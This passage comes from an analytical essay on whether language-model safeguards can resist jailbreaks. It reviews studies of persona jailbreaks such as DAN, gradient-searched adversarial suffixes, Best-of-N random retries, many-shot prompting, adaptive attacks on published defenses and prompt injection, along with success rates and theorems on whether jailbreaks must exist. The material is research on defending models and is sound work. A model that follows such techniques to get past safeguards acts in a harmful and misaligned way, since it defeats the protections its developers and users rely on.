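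Andreoletti considered only clear cases, like a request for a nerve agent recipe, where no trainer would have rewarded an answer. Models seem able to identify such requests as wrong, but changing the tense, language or file format has gotten some of them answered. Andreoletti inferred that the models had learned narrow substitutes for the intended rule, which produce refusals on requests like those in training but fail on others. Andreoletti calls this inner misalignment, meaning that a model has learned to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded.

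The restriction to clear cases matters because the rule isn't always simple. In the dispute over Fable 5, the model refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code, according to Katie Moussouris's account, which Willison quoted. A defender needs both services and an attacker could use either, so it's hard to say which answer was the mistake.

Other research supports the idea that safety training can teach a model to respond to narrow patterns instead of to harm itself. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that training a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt left it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found a related problem in the training data for classifiers. One dataset contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". Those labels are reasonable, but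 a classifier trained on them can learn that anything worded like a refusal is safe. Of the classifiers compared, one trained on this dataset was the most sensitive to refusal wording.

One commenter on Andreoletti's post objected that a language model isn't a single agent with one set of values. It can play many characters, and a jailbreak like DAN replaces the well-behaved assistant with another character, even though the assistant's own values may be fine. The commenter compared asking whether a language model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed.

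*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for part of this. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters and found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how far a model has moved from its default assistant character. Jailbreaks that assign a persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without one. When the researchers kept activity in two of the models within the assistant's normal range, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on tests of ability. These jailbreaks would still work perhaps a quarter to a third of the time, so persona switching seems to be a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

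Andreoletti accepted that it makes more sense to discuss the values of characters, but replied that users need the whole system to be safe. Developers would have to train a good character and make sure it stays in charge. Jailbreaks are strong evidence that the second part isn't easy. Lu and colleagues' results support this, since their models also drifted from the assistant character in long conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, when no one was attempting a jailbreak.

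Other commenters thought the models might have good values and simply be gullible. Some jailbreaks tell a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him it's a simulation, and few readers would conclude that he has no morals. One commenter added that a moral excuse would be useless against a model that had no moral views to appeal to. People fall for such stories too, a comparison Quintin Pope has also made. (The thread included a separate argument over whether a mathematical proof shows that some jailbreak must always exist.)

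Ye and colleagues' experiment counts against this defense for at least one attack. If the models had weighed the excuse, a good one should have worked much better than a ridiculous one. The attack arguably deceived the models about who wrote the text, but that is different from persuading them that an answer would do no harm.

A more direct test is whether models recognize that a request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one pattern of internal activity for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Artificially strengthening the harm pattern made models treat harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged a request harmful.

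Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used these patterns to compare three jailbreaks on small open models. To find the harm pattern, they averaged a model's activity on 300 harmful requests and subtracted its average activity on 300 harmless ones. They then measured how strongly each pattern appeared as the model read a jailbreak and as it wrote the reply:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Harm signal while writing |
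|---|---|---|---|
| DAN persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN fits Andreoletti's description of a model that registers the harm and answers anyway, but it fits the persona explanation equally well. The reworded request looks more like a case of the model being deceived, since the harm signal is missing at first. But the signal returns while the model is writing, and the model continues, whereas a person who had been deceived would be expected to stop once they noticed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that signs of recognition became clearer as a harmful reply got longer.

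This doesn't completely rule out the deception defense. A chemistry teacher explaining an explosive to a class knows the material is dangerous, and a model that believed a false story might register danger in the same way. The measurements show that the model detects harmful content, which isn't the same as judging that it shouldn't help.

Andreoletti seems right that refusal training taught something narrower than the rule. The evidence for inner misalignment is weaker, because a model can fail to apply a rule consistently without having a different goal. For example, a jailbroken chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without having the goal of arming anyone. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) more modestly calls a jailbreak "a failure of invariance", meaning that the answer changes when a request is put in a different form,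 even though its meaning stays the same.

### What is left for optimization to explain

In an older debate, Yudkowsky doubted that labeled examples would be enough to teach a system a general rule, and the results of refusal training have mostly supported him so far. But the models seem to have a fairly general idea of harm, which their training connected only loosely to refusing. Strengthening that connection is easier than teaching a missing idea. Chua and colleagues trained two models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, and the average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak fell to between a fifth and a quarter of what it had been. They didn't show that the improvement would last through a long search for new attacks.

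Some optimization was involved, but developers did much of it when they trained the model. Training adjusts a model until it scores well, and learning to open with an apology is an easy way to score well on refusals. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, and it arguably supports the older arguments better than the poems do. Still, almost any method of learning from examples can settle on a simple pattern that happens to fit them, so the result doesn't require especially strong optimization.

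These jailbreaks are about as good as evidence could be that safeguards leave gaps, at least for refusal training. A stronger search would beat the same safeguards too, since it could start with the same tricks. But like DAN, these jailbreaks are only weak evidence about what strong optimization would do to a safeguard that holds up in ordinary use.

Easy jailbreaks also make the effect of extra search hard to measure. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, five attempts would succeed 99% of the time, and a million more could add only about one percentage point. If the chance were one in a million, an attacker would need about 700,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of success, so a strong search would do far better than a weak one.

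## Does more search effort reliably find a way through?

Measuring the effect of extra search requires an attacker that keeps searching in the same way for a long time. People get bored and change their approach, so most of the measurements come from programs. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early program, which searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a harmful request. Nobody had to invent a story or a persona, and the suffixes often looked like nonsense.

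### Letting a program write the jailbreak

The program didn't look for a harmful answer directly. It looked for a suffix that made the model likely to open its reply by agreeing, which is often enough because refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens. In symbols, it minimized

loss = −log P(agreeable opening given the request and suffix).

The loss is 0 if the probability that the model opens that way is 1, and it rises by about 0.7 each time that probability halves. Because the program could read the model's weights, it could calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each possible change to the suffix would lower the loss. In each of 500 rounds, it tested promising changes and kept the best one.

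A single suffix built on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and a suffix built the same way worked on 84% of them for Meta's Llama 2. The best earlier program managed 35% on Llama 2. Zou and colleagues also tried suffixes built on open models against commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. They used 388 requests and counted a success if any of four suffixes worked:

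| Target | Plain request | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |

The high rate on GPT-3.5 may be partly due to Vicuna being trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make the two models similar. The program also missed easy jailbreaks. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked.

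Longer searches sometimes made transfer worse. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of a run and then started to fall, even though the loss on the open models was still decreasing slightly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the attackers were optimizing that loss as a proxy for success on the commercial models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that when suffixes were transferred between models, success rose quickly and then leveled off, however much computation went into the search.

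*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) later found that suffixes did not transfer reliably between models, particularly among those trained on human preferences, as ChatGPT was. Even when the program could read the weights of a larger Llama 2 model, two of its three suffixes got no harmful answers after 24 hours of searching. For *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), researchers built 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request to a small Google model. Most worked on at least a few other requests, but some suffixes worked on far more requests than others did, so an attacker can gain by building many and keeping the best.

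Many researchers have also scored an attack as successful whenever the reply lacks a stock refusal phrase. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this considerably overstates how well adversarial suffixes work.

In late 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still described gradient-based attacks on text as unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. The algorithms have since improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms and tested them on a classifier whose weights OpenAI had published. The best one got 80% of 40 new harmful requests past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm with the same computing budget. The older algorithms had fitted the one request they trained on almost perfectly but did much worse on new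 ones.

The agents progressed mostly by recombining and tuning methods people had already published, and they did much worse without a library of those methods. The computing budget for one attack does not include the work of developing those methods.

### Ten thousand blind tries

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can still try many versions of a request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random surface changes to a request, sent each version to the model and stopped at the first harmful answer. Failed attempts did not guide later ones. Given up to 10,000 tries at each of 159 harmful requests, the method succeeded on 89% of them with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had answered 0.6% of the same requests when asked once without changes.

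Most of the successes came early. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 tries were enough for 41% of the requests, and the next 9,900 added only 37 percentage points. A run of 100 tries against GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on about half the requests. Hughes and colleagues checked the apparent successes by hand, but they counted incomplete answers that contained relevant information.

After 500 tries, randomly changing the request had produced between 3.5 and 22 times as many successes as repeating it unchanged, depending on the model. But the successful versions weren't dependable jailbreaks, since sending one again produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The attacker had mostly succeeded by trying until an unlikely result came up, and the random changes made that result more likely.

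The success rate followed a fairly regular curve, which Hughes and colleagues fitted with the formula −log(success rate) = a·N^(−b), where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, so each doubling of N multiplies −log(success rate) by the same factor. For text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

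The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries cuts −log(success rate) roughly in half. If the trend continued, a million tries would succeed on about 93% of the requests.

### Where the power law comes from

This improvement is slower than it would be if tries were independent and every request were equally hard. In that case, if each try succeeded with probability p, all N tries at a request would fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59% of requests were still unanswered after 100 tries, so the share after 10,000 would have been 0.59^100, which is practically zero, but it was actually 22%.

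Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and confirmed that the remaining chance of failure on any one request did shrink exponentially with more attempts. But some requests were far harder than others, so once attempts on the easy ones had succeeded, the average depended mostly on the hardest ones.

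To see how this gives a power law, suppose p varies across requests with density b·p^(b−1) for p between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after N tries is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N · b·p^(b−1) dp ≈ Γ(1 + b) · N^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(1 + b) is a constant between about 0.89 and 1 when b is between 0 and 1. You can also see the result without doing the integral. The requests for which all N tries fail are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and with this density the share of requests with p below 1/N is exactly N^(−b).

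With b = 0.5, a tenth of all requests have less than a 1% chance per try, and one in a hundred has less than a 0.01% chance. The average request has a one in three chance. The table compares this mixture with a set of requests that all have a one in three chance:

| Tries | Still failing, varied requests | Still failing, identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 9% | about 10^−18 |
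| 10,000 | 0.9% | practically 0 |

For the varied requests, cutting the failures to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tries. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears only when the density near p = 0 has this shape. They found the same pattern when small language models repeatedly attempted math problems, so it isn't specific to safeguards and would appear in any set of tasks with enough very hard ones.

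The explanation also covers Llama 3 8B, an exception for which Hughes and colleagues found that success rose faster than a power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the budget, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a forecasting method. They used 100 tries per request to estimate how p varied, then predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Ranking attacks by single attempts can therefore mislead a developer about which is the bigger threat.

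Researchers still dispute the exact shape of the curve. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 tries on small open models and found that the exponent drifts as N grows. He explained the drift with a distribution of p that has fewer extremely hard requests, which means the last remaining requests should succeed somewhat sooner than a fixed power law predicts. Others had reported that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate, but Biroli thinks small test sets alone could produce this effect, because once only one or two requests are left, the average has to follow their exponential curves.

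All of these formulas assume that the tries are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate for N tries means little unless the tries differ from one another, and recommends counting the distinct replies they produce.

### Very hard or impossible?

A curve that rises over the measured range is not enough to support the older argument about search, because the failure rate will level off above zero if some requests have p = 0.

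Suppose 5% of requests are impossible in this sense and the rest follow the b = 0.5 mixture. After 100 tries, about 13% would still be failing. A mixture with b = 0.41 and no impossible requests would give the same 13%, so a tester who stopped at 100 tries couldn't tell the two apart. Even if 10,000 tries at one request all fail, its chance of success per try could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

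A few of the measured curves did flatten. Hughes and colleagues saw this with Claude 3 Opus but attributed it to errors by their automatic grader, which had stopped some searches early because it misclassified a harmless reply as harmful. That explanation seems plausible. Their data give no good reason to think that any of the requests were impossible, but don't rule it out.

These results are strong evidence that more search found more jailbreaks in 2024 models. They are also evidence of steeply diminishing returns. Whether an attacker reaches the last few percent depends on the resources each try takes and how long the developer lets them continue.

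### How strong is this kind of search?

One rough measure of optimization pressure is how rare the selected option is. Picking one option out of N takes log₂ N bits of selection, so doubling the number of tries adds one bit. Picking the one success out of 10,000 tries takes about 13 bits, and picking the largest of Garrabrant's million random numbers takes about 20.

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes, and singling out one of them takes about 300 bits, far more than thirteen. Blind repetition can therefore find a good suffix only if good ones are fairly common.

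A search with feedback can do much better than one without it in the same number of tries. A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10^20 combinations, so a thief trying them at random would almost certainly never open it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 200 tries. A gradient or a partly successful reply can provide similar feedback, although language is messier because the words in a prompt affect each other.

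The number of tries is a poor measure of optimization pressure when the attacker learns from failures. Blind repetition is a weak form of optimization, so a stronger search should be able to beat the same safeguards. But since 13 bits of optimization were enough to get past the leading models of 2024 on most requests, the results from blind repetition are better evidence about those models than about strong optimization in general.

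Attacks are hard to compare fairly because, as *Fair ASR* (2026) notes, many evaluations leave each attack with its original search settings. An attack can then look better designed than its rivals because it sent more queries to the target.

### More examples in the prompt

Attackers can also put more effort into a single prompt. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled long prompts with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on several kinds of request. In a test of malicious uses, the rate of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

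The curve was again a power law, this time in the number of examples n:

−log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K, averaged over requests.

C depends on how unlikely a harmful reply is at the start, and α on how fast the model learns the pattern. K is the floor that remains with unlimited examples. If K is zero, the probability of a harmful reply approaches 100% as the prompt grows, but if K is positive, it levels off below 100%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of power law for Llama 3.1 8B.

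Standard safety training made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not reduce α. Suppose α is 0.5 and more training doubles C. Ignoring K, an attacker could cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. That would be an obstacle if the model accepted only short prompts, but companies had been quickly raising the limit on prompt length. Even training the model to respond harmlessly to this particular attack did not stop it when the prompt was long enough.

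Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, and larger models tended to learn faster. The attack seems to exploit an ability that users want, which would make it hard to train away. Developers can still modify the prompt before the model responds to it. Schaeffer, who worked on both this study and the one on repeated tries, wrote that doing so cut the attack's success from 61% to 2% in one case. This kind of defense may help more than adding more of the same training.

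### Attacks designed for one defense

Nasr and colleagues tested whether 12 published defenses hold up when the attacker adapts to them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested with old jailbreaks or a generic search not tailored to the defense. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a competition with over 500 human participants, and picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defense.

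Most of the defenses then failed more than 90% of the time. Two that gave the model extra instructions had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but an adaptive search got past them over 95% of the time. Against a defense that trained a model on known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four classifiers tested still failed 71% of the time. Information about the defense also helped. One search beat a system called MELON 76% of the time without details of how it worked and 95% of the time with them.

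Many of these tests involved prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The attacker faces a similar search problem but gets around a different rule.

Attacks on circuit breakers, a jailbreak defense, allow a rough comparison of blind and guided search. With 10,000 random tries per request, Hughes and colleagues got past the defense on 52% of requests. Using reinforcement learning, Nasr and colleagues got past it on 100% of the requests they tried from the same benchmark. Guided search did better, as the lock example suggests, but the set-ups differed, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much guidance helps.

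People still did better than the automated search on a selected set of scenarios. Together, the human participants beat every defense, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But the study didn't equalize search effort, and hundreds of people working for prizes or reputation also put in a lot of it.

These results strongly support the claim that search finds gaps. They are less informative about how the required effort rises, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave it some information an ordinary user wouldn't see, such as a classifier's confidence score. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of processors isn't secure in the way a good cipher is. That is a reasonable standard for judging a security claim, although needing a day on a cluster would deter many attackers.

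### When the defender spends more too

So far, the attacker has searched against a fixed defense. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) gave both sides more compute. They mostly studied models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email, because it is easy to check whether an attack on these models worked. The defender used adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking the model and training it to resist the attacks that worked.

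On several tasks, the training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But for every model size compared, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. For example, suppose the attacker needs 1.74 times as much computation each time the defender doubles its own. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times its starting amount, and the attacker uses only about 256 times its starting amount.

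The attacker's advantage shrank as the models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggested that, if the trend continued, sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Their largest models had about 12 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. Training models to resist text added at the end of an input also did not reliably protect them, at any size, when the attacker put the text at the beginning. Claude's resistance was similarly narrow, covering role-play but not other jailbreaks.

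*Risk Under Pressure* found that going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against compute-intensive gradient searches but almost none against ready-made jailbreaks that need little compute. Model size alone was a weak defense because an attacker would choose the ready-made jailbreaks.

A defender can also have the model reason for longer before it replies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. The attacker succeeded more often with more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

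Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The testers still succeeded at the highest level, but they needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, about twice the 11.0 they needed at the lowest. The three levels in between differed little from one another. Jailbreaks that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when tried against the lowest level and 19% against the highest.

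Longer reasoning has limits as a defense. An attacker can sometimes induce a model to reason less. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but become less robust if the attacker can see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it may do little for the least robust models, which need it most.

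One exception was the tests with harmful requests, where a program that kept rewording the request usually succeeded within a few attempts, and longer reasoning made little difference. The program often removed the obvious bad intent and asked for information with both harmless and harmful uses. Zaremba and colleagues wrote that attackers found "loopholes" in these ambiguous tasks, although they partly blamed a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policy. The policy may have allowed some of the answers that the grader counted as successful attacks.

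This fits Yudkowsky's point about incomplete specifications. In the arithmetic tests, the right answer was exact, and more reasoning helped the model stick to it. But even human judges often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so a model can apply the rule very carefully and still give an attacker something useful.

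## Is there a proof that some jailbreak always exists?

Even 10,000 failed tries can't show that a request is impossible to jailbreak. A proof could settle the question, and people arguing about jailbreaks sometimes cite one. Several theorems show that jailbreaks must exist under certain assumptions, but most prove less than the papers' titles suggest.

If a model has one jailbreak, it is easy to prove that it has infinitely many. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves this by contradiction. If the list were finite, one jailbreak would be the longest, and adding a harmless sentence that the model ignores would make a longer one that still works. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to security. With no limit on prompt length, a system can have infinitely many jailbreaks even if all of them are padded copies of one that is practically impossible to find.

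### A few sentences from the wrong source

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the result that people cite most often. They treated a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good sources give to a passage, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone types anything. The proof assumes that safety training makes α very small but not zero.

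A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad source after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

The odds rise if the prompt is something the bad source would be much more likely to write. A number β measures the difference between the sources. A sentence drawn from the bad source typically multiplies the odds by at least e^β. Suppose α is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, and β is 10. After one such sentence, the odds of the bad source are about 1 to 22,000. After two they are even, and after three they are 22,000 to 1.

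Wolf and colleagues scored behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They proved that some prompt with a length of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad source's level, or below it. For Meta's Llama models, they estimated that log 1/α was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, those ranges give a prompt of two to seven sentences.

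The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behavior rarer does little to lengthen the prompt. With β at 10, safety training would have to reduce α to about 10^(−433) for the guaranteed length to reach 100 sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and showing the user only the best-behaved one would add less than one sentence to that length. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in a safety-trained model than in the same model before training. They conjectured that the training might make bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt.

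### What Wolf and colleagues did not prove

The theorem only guarantees that a prompt can bring the model down to the bad source's level. If that source never averages worse than −0.3, the guarantee stops near −0.3. A commenter on Andreoletti's post called this work solid mathematical proof that developers can't fix jailbreaking. The commenter said a long enough prompt could raise the probability of any behavior the model might show to "levels arbitrarily close to 1", but withdrew that claim after rereading the paper.

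The abstract describes a result about any behavior with a nonzero probability, but the theorem also requires the bad source to stay bad after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. A model that gives a harmful reply once in a billion tries, but has no consistently bad source behind it, wouldn't meet these conditions. Wolf and colleagues defended the mixture assumption by pointing out that training text comes from many sources, some of them toxic. The success of personas like DAN is consistent with this, but nobody can extract the two sources from a real model to check.

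An attacker can't extract them either, although the proof builds its prompts by drawing sentences from the bad source. For their experiments, Wolf and colleagues approximated the bad source by training a copy of Llama 2 to express the negative side of a trait such as agreeableness. When they fed its sentences to the original model, that model's behavior turned negative after about three. An attacker can therefore use an approximation of the bad source, at least for traits like these. Without one, an attacker learns from the proof only that a short prompt exists. If a sentence is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^270 possible three-sentence prompts.

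The theorem also applies only when the prompt is the sole influence on a model after training. It doesn't cover separate classifiers, or methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it writes, such as keeping that activity within the normal range for the assistant character. For this reason, Wolf and colleagues recommended more work on methods that adjust internal activity.

### Counting possible models

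*Mission Impossible* (2024) gives a lower bound on the chance that safety training produces a model that someone can jailbreak on a given topic. Readers can easily mistake this for the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose a model has n possible answers to a request, of which n₀ are harmful. Any model then corresponds to some way of dividing 100% of the probability among the n answers. The share of all possible divisions that give the harmful answers a combined probability above a threshold p is

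Σ C(n − 1, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − 1 − j), summed from j = 0 to n₀ − 1,

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1. With 100 answers, three of them harmful, and a threshold of 1%, the share is 92%. With only one harmful answer, it is 37%.

But this share equals a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any division, and refusal training aims for the other 8%. If refusal training made models in that region 13 times as common as their share of the space, the calculation would guarantee nothing. The threshold is also low. Someone willing to try hundreds of times can easily get a harmful answer from a model that gives one 1% of the time, but most people wouldn't call that a reliable jailbreak.

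The full argument also assumes that harmful answers keep some probability after safety training, and that the attacker can find queries that shift the model's output by a certain amount. Anyone who doubts that a search would succeed doubts the second assumption, so the theorem can't be used to persuade them.

### Hiding a request from a weaker classifier

Cryptographers have studied whether a classifier outside the model could block every jailbreak. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) based their proof in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up. In the standard version, the solver must square a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows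 the primes and can use a shortcut.

In their proof, Ball and colleagues hide a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random digits. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose among likely words, so they use the puzzle's digits as those numbers to generate a prompt that reads as normal and innocent. A model that can recover the digits and has time for t steps can find the hidden request and answer it, while a classifier without that much time can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

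In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the classifier gets t^ε steps when the model takes t steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, the classifier gets a million steps, so the model does a million times as much work. Commercial classifiers are also much smaller than the models they protect, but probably not a million times smaller.

Ball and colleagues proved that there is a model that no such classifier can protect. They constructed this model themselves and gave it a special mode for finding and solving the puzzles. They justified this by noting that a classifier designed by someone who can't inspect the model has to work for every possible model. This is a good argument for letting regulators see inside models, which Ball and colleagues recommend. It is less relevant to a developer, who can inspect the model and has no reason to build in such a mode.

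Their theorem about output classifiers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the classifier has more computing power than the model. But it also requires harm that takes far more computation to recognize than the classifier can perform. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledged that output classifiers are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A readable recipe for a nerve agent is probably closer to that case.

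They also tested two small commercial classifiers on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. About 34% got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma. When the prompts were encoded, Llama Guard missed between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding, while ShieldGemma still missed between 78% and 92%. These results show that a classifier can miss a request that a stronger model might decode. The tests didn't use real time-lock puzzles, and a developer could block most unreadable text, though this would also block some legitimate requests. Such a filter wouldn't stop the prompts in the proof, because they look ordinary.

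An earlier version of the paper had the more sweeping title *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), went further, and the article concluded that there would seemingly always be a way around any safeguard. The theorems don't show this for a layered defense, in which the model can also refuse a request after decoding it. Ball and colleagues also overreached when they concluded that resources for safety must at least match resources for capability. They compared the computation a classifier and a model use on a prompt, which has little to do with how a company divides its budget.

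*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar limit for defenses that wrap around a model and process its inputs. Such a defense can't eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, which roughly means that it treats similar prompts similarly. A classifier with a sharp cutoff might avoid this limit because it can block one prompt and allow an almost identical one.

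### Existing is not the same as findable

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the existence of a bad input doesn't make defense infeasible. Secure systems have such inputs too, "usually in the form of the correct password or signing key", and they stay secure because finding one takes too much computation. This critic understated Wolf and colleagues' theorem, describing it as a proof that a model can repeat something it has already said. The theorem covers a whole kind of behavior, including sentences the model has never produced. But the critic was right that an input can exist and still be too hard to find. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and testing them all at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years.

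Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that machine learning systems can have this kind of protection. They started with a program that sorts inputs into categories and makes mistakes when an attacker changes an input slightly. They attached a digital signature to each genuine input and had the program reject any input with an invalid signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still find a harmful change and forge a signature for it by trying every possibility. A realistic attacker can't, unless they break the cryptography. In another version, the program had to give every input one of two labels instead of rejecting any. Its error rate was close to zero against realistic attackers and about 50% against unlimited ones.

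*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves the opposite for some simple kinds of data, such as strings of independent random bits. If the program already makes mistakes at some constant rate, an efficient attack can find harmful changes. Garg and colleagues left open which situation applies to practical tasks like recognizing images, and neither result settles the question for chatbots. The signature method is hard to apply to chatbots because they have to answer questions from strangers, and nobody is in a position to sign the harmless ones.

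Jailbreaks also differ from passwords in ways that help the attacker. A well-designed password system uses a random key and gives no feedback on wrong guesses, whereas a model's jailbreaks follow from how it learned language, and attackers can use partly successful replies to guide their search. The password comparison shows that a system can be secure even though a bad input exists, but it gives no reason to think that today's chatbots are secure.

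These theorems mainly support the older arguments' claim that safeguards leave gaps, and only for systems that meet the theorems' assumptions. They give much less support to the claim that a feasible search will find the gaps. Wolf and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the bad source, and *Mission Impossible* assumes one who can already find queries that shift the output. Ball and colleagues did prove that their jailbreaks take little computation to make, but only for a model designed to unlock them.

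Suppose someone is 99% sure that a safeguard has gaps and thinks a feasible search would have a 50% chance of finding one if they exist. A proof that gaps exist would raise their overall probability of a successful search from 49.5% to 50%. Evidence that changed their estimate of how likely a search is to find an existing gap would matter far more, and it has to come from measuring what searches cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this by estimating the minimum an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

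## Have layered defenses made universal jailbreaks costly enough to count against the argument?

The safeguards that simple tricks defeated in 2022 and 2023 relied mostly on refusal training. Leading companies have since added more layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them in the same conversation. The request must pass an input classifier, the model must answer rather than refuse, and the answer must pass an output classifier.

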